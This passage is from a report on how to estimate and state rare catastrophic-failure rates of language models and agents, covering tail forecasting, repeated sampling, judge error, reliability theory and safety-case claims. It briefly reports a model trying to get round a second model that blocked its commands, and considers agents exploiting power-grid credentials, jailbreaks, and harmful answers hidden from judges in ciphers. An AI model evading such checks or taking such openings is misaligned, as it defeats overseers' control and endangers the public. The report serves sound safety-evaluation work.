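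The risk over a long deployment also depends on what the 1% measures. If it is the probability that the model has had a flaw since its release, running the service for ten years still carries a 1% chance of disaster. If a new flaw has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the risk over ten years is 9.6%. A first year without disaster would make a flaw that was there from the start less likely, but would barely change the probability that one appears later.

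### Expected failures and the chance of any failure

A developer should report both figures because each leaves out information that the other gives. "Ten expected failures" could describe a service that fails about once every five weeks or one that almost never fails but might one day fail a thousand times. "A 1% chance of any failure" doesn't specify whether there would be one failure or a thousand.

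Which figure matters more depends on how harm accumulates. If each failure adds the same amount of damage, the three cases are equally bad on average. If one failure is already a catastrophe, the chance of any failure matters more, and the independent case is about 100 times as bad as the shared flaw. The expected number of failures still matters, since a thousand blackouts would be far worse than one.

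When an agent commits the act itself, the failure is the catastrophe. When a chat model gives help, the attacker still has to use it, and most might fail. If each attacker who received help had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance of at least one would be about 0.95% with independent failures, 0.10% with private methods and 0.095% with the shared flaw. The gap between independent failures and the shared flaw shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. The risk now depends mainly on how many different attackers the model helps, which averages 9.6 a year in the independent case and one a year in the other two.

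A quick response can reduce the number of failures without changing the chance of the first. If the shared flaw was present from 1 January and the developer fixed it after a month, the bad year would have about 83 failures instead of 1,000, but the deployment risk would still be 1%. A developer whose safety plan relies on detecting and fixing failures therefore needs to show that the first few would be tolerable.

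### Fresh inputs and repeated attempts

Repeated attempts on the same input are also not independent, because they share one per-input failure probability, q. When each request is a fresh draw from the reference distribution, only the average q matters.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) represents the variation in q between inputs with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to a few attempts on each harmful query and uses it to predict success over many more. If q follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the average chance of at least one success in k attempts on the same input is

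1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The table applies this to the invented service, with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. These values give an average q of 1%, although about half of all inputs have a q below 1 in 10,000.

| How attackers make their 1,000 requests | Chance of any failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 different inputs, once each | 99.996% |
| 100 inputs, 10 times each | 99.93% |
| 10 inputs, 100 times each | 91% |
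| One input, 1,000 times | 37% |

The expected number of failures is 10 in every row. An attacker who rewords each refused request instead of repeating it moves up the table.

Predictions of this kind depend on the shape of the curve near zero, where a small test gives little information. After ten refusals, an input with a q of 1 in 10,000 looks the same as one with a q of 1 in 100 million. The first would probably fail within 10,000 further attempts, and the second almost certainly would not.

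### Forecasting from the riskiest test inputs

A deployment usually contains far more inputs than any test, so its riskiest input is probably riskier than anything the testers saw. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how much riskier. They call q the "elicitation probability" and forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

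- *Worst-query risk* is the highest q among the n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose q exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

Aggregate risk is the deployment risk for a known set of queries, provided the model samples each answer independently. It can be high when the other two are low. If 10,000 queries each have a q of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query passes the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

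The forecast of worst-query risk takes five steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries from the same distribution as the deployment's queries, and estimate q for each.
2. Convert each q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this runs from 1 in 1,000 for the highest to 1 in 100 for the tenth.
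4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, then convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the distribution of the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that for the scores this form is the Gumbel distribution, for which the line becomes straight at the high end.

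A simplified example, with a line through two points instead of ten, shows how quickly the forecast can rise. In a test of 1,000 queries, let the tenth-highest q be 10⁻⁵ and the highest 10⁻³. Moving from the tenth-highest to the highest, which is ten times rarer, multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. Extending the line multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

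| Rarity of the query | Its q | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000, from the test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000, from the test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸ | 1 in 63, forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁰⁸ | 1 in 12, forecast |

No test query had a chance of producing a failure, q, above 0.1%, yet the forecast q for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 8%. The same line, read in the other direction, gives the behaviour frequency, with about one query in 32 million expected to have a q above 50%. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw many random values of q, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for rare ones, and put them into the formula.

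The researchers tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude trained to comply with every request wrote 100,000 queries intended to extract the answer. In most of the experiments, q was the probability that the target model would produce a particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any answers. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes of test and deployment they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

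Forecasts of aggregate risk that extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were typically off by a factor of about 20. A developer can use such forecasts as a warning that a failure nobody has seen is likely to appear, but not to certify that the risk is low, because the true risk could easily be 10% when the forecast is 0.5%.

The probability of one particular sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same help. So in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Their estimates of the worst query's risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, though the largest simulated deployment had only 10,000 queries. An answer that contains the key information isn't necessarily useful to an attacker.

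The method assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers adjust their requests to the model's answers, or if new uses attract new kinds of query. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would cover six. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking this directly would require an enormous test.

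### What later work has added

To avoid relying on one fixed sentence, Angell and colleagues steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it than the copy. This estimates q for harmful answers of any wording, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most people outside the developer lack.

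Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to predict the worst of a set of unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a q no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n unseen queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 99.9% of queries fall below the threshold, a thousand unseen ones have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. They tested the method by randomly splitting 7,725 paraphrased queries, using 30% for estimation and 70% as the deployment, and the prediction matched the results well. However, the paraphrases came from only 309 original queries, so most of the "unseen" ones were probably rewordings of queries in the estimation set. The experiment is weaker evidence about requests with entirely new goals.

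*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that the forecast by Jones and colleagues can be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of input that the deployment contains. For all eleven models tested, the forecast underestimated the chance that an answer to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word.

An extreme case shows why. If a model always fails on one kind of input, and that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores would then come from other inputs and show no sign of the problem, while a deployment of 100,000 queries would produce about ten failures. A jailbreak that nobody has invented yet is also a rare kind of input, so the forecast is least reliable for the failures that a developer worried about catastrophic misuse most needs to predict.

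The same study proposes training models to make their failures easier to forecast. In two small artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. It is unknown whether this would work for catastrophic requests to a leading model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers now estimate the probability of rare failures across whole distributions of inputs or for a single prompt.

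### Treating every answer as an independent trial

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) takes a simpler approach, borrowed from the stress testing of electronics. Testers send the same prompts many times, sometimes at higher temperatures to bring out failures sooner, and treat each answer as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure. They multiply the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of failures.

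Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark. Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 in a conventional evaluation with three answers per prompt, but their failure rates with 100 answers per prompt implied very different numbers of failures.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
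| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers that don't explicitly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Some of the contrast with the conventional scores comes from the scoring rules, which gave half marks to an answer that did not explicitly refuse. The "100,000 queries" are queries like the benchmark's prompts, so these numbers don't apply to ordinary traffic.

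Broadwater describes independence as a practical approximation and says that the framework does not model correlated failures or users who adapt. The multiplication is still valid if failures are correlated, because expected numbers add up whether or not failures are independent. Correlation becomes a problem when someone uses the same rate to calculate the chance of no failures, or puts error bars on it. The 9,000 answers from each model come from only 90 prompts, and a hundred answers to one prompt give much less information about a new prompt than one answer to each of a hundred different prompts. Broadwater therefore warns that error estimates based on independence may be too optimistic.

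Stress testing is useful when failures are common enough to appear in the test and a developer wants to know their average rate. The method of Jones and colleagues is for failures that may never appear in the test, where the risk depends on a few unusual inputs that an average over 90 prompts would probably miss.

### From attacker effort to yearly harm

For misuse, a developer may have measured the effort needed to defeat its safeguards rather than a failure rate per request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert that effort into expected yearly harm. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical developer and novice attackers with less than $30,000. An "attempt" means a novice spends more than two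 weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one specified route.

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of such an attempt. Paid testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many useful answers each tester obtains over time. The developer separately measures how long an attacker would need to get around an account ban and adds that time to the testers' totals. The result is E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

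The next step converts this time into a lower chance of success. A novice who makes Q requests per day would need r/Q days to make r requests without safeguards, and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards don't change which requests the novice makes or their order, so the chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards equals the chance after r/Q days without them.

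Finally, the developer combines these chances with experts' estimates of how long attackers are willing to work:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

AISI presents an "uplift model" as the link between the performance of safeguards and overall risk. The developer calculates the average harm over the time that different attackers invest, once with the safeguarded model available and once with no model at all. The difference is the harm that the model adds.

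The table is calculated for the invented service's 100 attackers, assuming that each makes one attempt a year and spends a day evading safeguards for every day of useful work with the model. An attacker who works for 12 months therefore makes as much progress as one who works for six months with the unprotected model.

| Time invested | Attempts per year | Chance of success with no model | With an unprotected model | With a safeguarded model |
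|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 9 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 1 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.029 | 0.28 | 0.058 |

If each success did $10 billion of damage, expected yearly harm would be $290 million with no model, $2.8 billion with an unprotected model and $580 million with a safeguarded one. The safeguarded model would therefore add $290 million of harm a year, almost nine tenths less than the unprotected model would add. Its safeguards stop nobody outright, but they reduce harm because most of these attackers give up before they can succeed.

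The calculation shows every guess it relies on without making any of them more accurate. Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. Experts have little data for estimating the other inputs, which are the number of attempts, the attackers' patience and the damage. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose conservative values.

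One of those assumptions is that attempts are independent, which a universal jailbreak would violate by helping every attacker at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate such a jailbreak suddenly making the safeguards useless. In their example, risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because attackers who are partway through an attempt still need time to finish. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of noticing the problem, so it acts in time.

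The three months are specific to the values chosen for the example. The margin would disappear if attackers needed only a few days or a handful of answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem. It would also shrink if attackers kept the jailbreak secret, because the developer's month begins only when the developer notices the danger. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no additional attempts, although publicity might well attract some.

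A developer can include this shared cause in the expected harm. In the invented example, a 10% chance that a universal jailbreak stays open all year would raise the expected number of successes from 0.058 to 0.080, since the safeguarded model would behave like the unprotected one in a tenth of years. Expected yearly damage would rise from $580 million to about $800 million, and would be $2.8 billion in a year with the jailbreak.

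## Matching the test evidence to the claim

A developer has to estimate a failure rate from a test before converting that rate into deployment risk. The test supports a claim only if the claim uses the unit that the testers sampled independently. Suppose ten testers each write ten prompts asking for catastrophic help, and the model answers every prompt 100 times. The resulting 10,000 outputs provide different amounts of evidence for different claims.

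| Claim about | What the test has to sample independently | Number in this test |
|---|---|---|
| One of these prompts | Outputs for that prompt | 100 |
| New prompts from these testers | Prompts | 100 |
| New testers | Testers | 10 |
| New versions of the model | Versions | 1 |

### Many outputs from few prompts

For a claim about new prompts, the 10,000 outputs amount to 10,000 independent trials only if every prompt has the same per-input failure probability, q. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on the others, the second answer to a prompt adds nothing to the first, and the test contains only 100 trials. Most tests fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians, who face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, use this correction:

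effective number of trials = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

N is the total number of outputs and m is the number per prompt. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the variance of q between prompts divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average of q. It is 0 if all prompts have the same q, and 1 if the model always fails on some prompts and never on the others.

The beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which gave the invented service an average q of 1%, has ρ = 1/11. With 100 outputs per prompt, the divisor is 1 + 99/11 = 10, so the 10,000 outputs give as much information as 1,000 independent trials. If the measured failure rate is 1%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%, instead of the 0.8% to 1.2% that 10,000 independent trials would give.

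More outputs from the same prompts would hardly help, because 100 prompts with this ρ are never equivalent to more than 100/ρ, or 1,100, independent trials. Sending 10,000 different prompts once each would take the same computing time and give the full 10,000.

Prompts can form clusters too, for example if a tester wrote ten of them from one template. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones, and recommends recording which responses share a user, a conversation or a state of the service. Without those records, nobody can later correct for the clustering.

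The developer also cannot make the correction when the test finds no failures, because all the prompts look equally safe and the results give no estimate of ρ. The cautious choice is to count each prompt as one trial, which is valid whatever the correlation.

### When a test finds no failures

The 95% upper bound on a failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of no failure in n independent trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%:

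upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

If the model in the test above never failed, its 100 prompts would support an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate for new prompts. A developer who treated the outputs as 10,000 independent trials would claim a bound of 0.03%. Ten unsuccessful testers support an upper bound of 26% on the chance that a new tester succeeds.

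To keep its yearly risk to 1%, the invented chat service can fail on no more than about 1 in 100,000 catastrophic requests, if failures are independent. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, which is about as many catastrophic requests as the service would receive in 300 years.

A model that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, would have a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. A model ten times better would pass about 74% of the time. The developer could plan a longer test that allows failures, but supporting the same claim would then take about 474,000 trials if the test allows one failure, or 630,000 if it allows two.

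When a test does find failures, the developer should compare the upper bound, not the measured rate, with the limit. In Zhao's hypothetical customer-support service, the limit is 2.5% of conversations, the measured rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The evidence does not support accepting the service, though it doesn't prove that the true rate is above the limit.

### Testing on one distribution and claiming about another

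Testers often want to try difficult requests more frequently than real users send them. They can draw test inputs from a distribution T and correct the result to fit the deployment distribution P. If yᵢ is 1 when the model fails on test input xᵢ and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated failure rate in deployment is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σᵢ yᵢ × P(xᵢ)/T(xᵢ)

In the earlier example of an unusual format, 1% of catastrophic requests use the format, and the model fails on 20% of those and 0.8% of the rest. A tester who sends 5,000 unusual requests and 5,000 ordinary ones will see about 1,040 failures, a rate of 10.4%. Each ordinary request has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and each unusual one has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The corrected rate is (40 × 1.98 + 1,000 × 0.02)/10,000, or 0.99%.

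Large weights make the estimate sensitive to a few test results. If a group makes up 10% of deployment but only 10 of 10,000 test inputs, each of those ten inputs has a weight of 100, and a single failure among them adds a full percentage point to the estimate. A common way to measure this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 925.

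Reweighting breaks down completely when the test leaves out inputs that occur in deployment. Zhao notes that weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions. If the test excludes a share u of deployment inputs, and the model fails on a share f of the rest, then

(1 − u) × f ≤ deployment failure rate ≤ (1 − u) × f + u

If 1% of catastrophic requests arrive in languages that nobody tested, the failure rate could be as high as 1% even if the model never fails in any other language. To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from tests alone, the kinds of request that testers leave out would have to make up less than 1 in 100,000 of all catastrophic requests. Testers can estimate that share for languages or file types, but not for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

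### Importance sampling over outputs

The same weighting can also apply to outputs, which helps when the model rarely fails on a given prompt. Angell and colleagues weight outputs from their copy of the model steered towards harmful answers. They steer the copy by averaging the model's internal activations separately on safe and unsafe examples, then adding a multiple of the difference to the copy's activations as it writes. They keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by having the copy write only the opening words and the original write the rest.

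For k outputs drawn from the copy, the estimated failure probability of the original on that prompt is

q̂ = (1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p_original(xᵢ)/p_copy(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the judge labels the output harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose half the copy's outputs are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. Out of 500 outputs, about 250 would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so q̂ would be 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need 10,000 outputs to expect even one failure.

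In practice, the saving was the factor of 10 to 20 already mentioned. Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm the lowest estimates. For example, they estimated 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

The estimate can also be far too low if the copy fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original writes a harmful list once in a million outputs and a harmful story once in 100,000. The copy writes the harmful list half the time, but the story no more often than the original. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the copy has a 99% chance of containing no harmful story. The estimate would then be about 1 in a million, although the true figure is 11 in a million.

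Importance sampling reduces the number of outputs needed, but not the number of prompts. Even if the developer knew q exactly for each of the 100 prompts above, those prompts would provide only as much evidence as 1,100 trials for a claim about new prompts. The method also doesn't estimate the risk from an attacker whose inputs nobody has seen. Angell and colleagues tested single questions to models without a separate reasoning stage, and say that extending the method to whole conversations would require a model of how users respond.

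### When the judge makes mistakes

A test counts what the judge labels as failures, which may differ from the real ones. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the true criterion for success, and stress that conclusions about safety concern the second. If s is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

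Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in a million, the judge catches 90% of failures, and it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable answers. In a test of a million answers, it would flag about 1,000 acceptable ones and probably the one real failure. The measured rate would be about 0.1%, the same as for a model that never fails.

In principle, the developer could correct for false alarms by rearranging the formula to p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f). But to detect a failure rate of 1 in a million, it would have to know the false positive rate f to within about 1 in a million. If f is 1 in 1,000, measuring it that precisely would take nearly 4 billion answers that people had already confirmed as acceptable, so the judge's verdicts alone cannot establish the claim.

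An expert can review the roughly 1,000 flagged answers in a few days. If the expert labels them correctly, this removes the false alarms, and the measured rate becomes p × s.

Reviewing only the flagged answers cannot find failures that the judge missed. If a test finds no confirmed failures in n independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate therefore rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s), where s is the share of failures the judge catches. The test of the invented service then needs 375,000 trials instead of 300,000 if the judge catches 80% of failures, and 3 million if it catches 10%.

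The developer therefore needs to estimate s, which requires real failures to test the judge on. It can produce them with a copy of the model that has no safeguards, but these may be easier to detect than failures disguised at an attacker's request. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers is a fairer test, but a very weak one when failures are rare. If experts read 3,000 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong, they have shown only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 contain a missed failure.

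A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhao points out that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, and recommends expert audits within each important group of requests. If both judges miss every harmful answer written in a cipher, s is zero for those answers, and more trials will not expose them. Angell and colleagues add that a misaligned model that is capable enough might produce harmful outputs that escape detection.

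### The classic argument against testing alone

Software engineers reached the limits of testing long before language models, mainly because of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They ask what someone should believe after software has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

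t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

For the invented service, with requests in place of hours, 99,000 trials without a failure would give a 1% chance of any failure in the next 1,000 requests. This is about a third of the 300,000 trials calculated above because the 1% is an average over all the failure rates the observer still considers possible, whereas the 300,000 trials give 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. Littlewood and Strigini say that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

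Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem, because large faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In a military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so they argue that only a long run without failure justifies confidence in the repaired system. A developer that patches a jailbreak after 200,000 successful trials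 therefore cannot simply run the remaining 100,000. The same applies after an update, unless the developer has other evidence that the update left refusals unchanged.

Standards bodies have partly accepted the argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

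### How much of the argument applies to language models

Butler and Finelli allow that extreme reliability may be testable in a system that rarely receives an input but that testers can run quickly. They set this exception aside because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second.

A chat model fits the exception well. The invented service receives about three catastrophic requests a day, while a developer could collect 300,000 test answers in about eight hours if each took ten seconds and 100 ran at once. Agents that work for days do not fit the exception because testing them takes too long. If each run took 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra in AISI's cyber tests, 300,000 runs would take about 1,460 years one after another, or about a year and a half with 1,000 running at once.

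Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheaper computing had made very extensive testing feasible for ordinary software too, so doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the judge could be trusted. The same is true of chat models. Getting 300,000 answers is easy, but writing 300,000 independent, realistic requests and judging the answers is hard.

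The classic argument also assumes that test inputs resemble those in use, and this assumption fails when attackers adapt. The argument understates the difficulty in this respect, because even 300,000 trials without a failure support a claim only about attackers who send the same kinds of request as the testers.

Developers who combine safeguards to reach a very low failure rate can multiply the individual rates only if the safeguards fail independently. If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 catastrophic requests and a separate filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful answers, the pair would then fail once in a million requests. Butler and Finelli rejected similar reasoning about flight systems that run several separately written programs and take a vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than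 independence would predict.

If their failures are not independent, the model and filter could both fail on as many as 1 in 1,000 requests. Attackers make joint failures more likely because they can look for a single input that defeats both, such as a request for an answer in a code the filter cannot read. To show a failure rate of 1 in a million by testing, the developer would need to test the model and filter together rather than separately, and see no failures in 3 million trials.

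### Using other evidence

The main reply to the classic argument is that nobody has to start from ignorance. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is not certain of their own claim about a system's failures. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the model in the example fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 catastrophic requests, and has no opinion about the failure rate if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the model fails on every such request, and the yearly risk is 2.0%.

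If the model then completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, such an extreme flaw is no longer plausible, and the worst-case yearly risk falls to about 1.0%. An observer with no prior belief would need 99,000 failure-free trials to reach the same figure. Most of the reassurance comes from the expert's judgment, because a model that failed on 1 in 10,000 requests, ten times the expert's limit, would still have a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 trials.

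The expert's 99% therefore needs a justification, and a developer's track record provides little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If five earlier models had all met the target, the probability would be 6/7, or 86%. Even that is generous for language models, because nobody has established that earlier models had failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and a new model may differ greatly from its predecessors.

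Knowing how a system behaves near a tested input can also help. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* combines the operational profile of an image classifier with measurements of how often small changes to an image alter its label, so that one tested image can provide evidence about similar images. For language models, Angell and colleagues' paraphrases showed that similar wording is a poor guide to similar risk, so a model's refusal of one wording is weak evidence that it will refuse another.

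For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes argue that a program has no relevant faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for this "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate above zero. A language model that samples its outputs usually assigns even harmful answers a small probability, so perfection is not a realistic claim for the model itself. It is more realistic for a simple barrier outside the model, such as a network with no connection to the power grid.

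The limit to what tests can support depends on the system and on the evidence available for it. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit at 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. A chat model facing a fixed, well-sampled distribution of requests is a good candidate for quantification, while an open-ended agent, or any model facing attackers who adapt, is a poor one.

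When testing cannot show that software meets the required failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) advised designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to meet it. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from ever assuming that safety-critical software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

The company with the software-maintenance agent could follow this advice. The agent came across working credentials for the power grid in 1 of every 500 episodes. If a separate access control made 99% of those credentials useless, a usable opening would remain in 1 of every 50,000 episodes, so even an agent that took every opening could cause a blackout no more often than that. About 300 independent trials of the access control without a failure would support the 99% figure, whereas supporting the same blackout rate by testing the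 agent directly would take 150,000 episodes. The calculation assumes that the agent cannot find or create gaps in the control, so the 300 trials should include deliberate attempts to get around it.

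## Writing the claim, and examining one that looks strong

Once a developer knows what its tests support, it has to write the claim so that someone else can check it. A complete claim has eight entries: the act and the rule for failure, the unit, who or what chooses the inputs, the horizon, the assumed dependence, the evidence and the confidence level, the version and safeguards covered, and the events that would void the claim.

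Most of these entries appear in Zhao's specification for a customer-support service. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly ask jailbreak researchers to state a *threat model*, which consists of the criteria for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. They also want researchers to state how they combine the results of single attempts into one rate.

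The table fills in the form for the invented chat service and for the software-maintenance agent, using invented test results.

| Entry | Misuse of the chat service | The maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker has less than a 12% chance of getting catastrophic help | The agent causes a blackout in fewer than 1 in 30,000 episodes |
| Act and failure rule | One answer that experts judge to be real help with a catastrophic act | Any command that cuts off customers' power, whatever the agent writes about it |
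| Unit | One attacker with one goal, who makes ten attempts in any number of conversations | One episode of 200 actions |
| Who or what chooses the inputs | Attackers like last year's, with ordinary accounts and published jailbreaks | Staff who assign maintenance work, with nobody trying to hijack the agent |
| Horizon | One year, 100 attackers | One year, 10,000 episodes |
| Dependence assumed | Attackers don't share new methods | Openings arise independently of one another |
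| Evidence and confidence | 96 of 1,000 independent simulated attackers succeeded, so the 95% upper bound is 11.3%. Experts read every answer. | Last year's log has 20 openings, so the true average could be up to 31 a year. In 300 independent trials, nobody got past the access control, so it stops at least 99% of attempts. The joint confidence is at least 92.5%. |
| Version and safeguards | A named model version on the company's website, with its system prompt and filter | A named model version with fixed tools and network permissions, and the access control switched on |
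| Events that void the claim | A new model or filter, a newly published jailbreak, or signs that attackers make more attempts | A new model, tool, network or type of work, a change to the access control, or more than 31 openings in a year |

Neither claim is reassuring once a reader multiplies it by the horizon. The chat service could help up to 12 attackers a year, and is almost certain to help at least one. The agent's 1 in 30,000 allows up to a one-in-three chance of a blackout over 10,000 episodes. That limit assumes the agent takes every opening it gets. With 31 openings and a 1% chance of getting past the access control each time, the expected number of blackouts is 0.31. The completed form also shows the company what to improve. With about 9,300 successful trials of the access control instead of 300, the same log would support a yearly risk limit of 1%.

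Zhao suggests checking such a specification by asking whether independent assessors could use it to construct the same units and interpret outcomes consistently. The phrase "real help" in the first column would probably fail this check until the developer attached sample answers with the experts' verdicts.

The developer should also record which versions of the test and the judge it used, because a change in either can alter the measured rate even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI tested how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a second model that had blocked one of its commands. The rate was 5% on the original test and 7.3% on a slightly updated one.

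The system prompt also affects the refusal rate. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. It had found the same for Claude Opus 5 in July, when it compared claude.ai with the API without a system prompt. A business that uses the API with its own prompt therefore can't rely on a rate measured on claude.ai.

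Two claims are comparable only if these entries match. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Doctors would reject that comparison no matter how many patients took part.

### A score that requires no refusals

Suppose a developer announces that "the model behaves safely in 99.9999% of queries". The announcement specifies the unit and none of the other entries, but it sounds like very strong protection.

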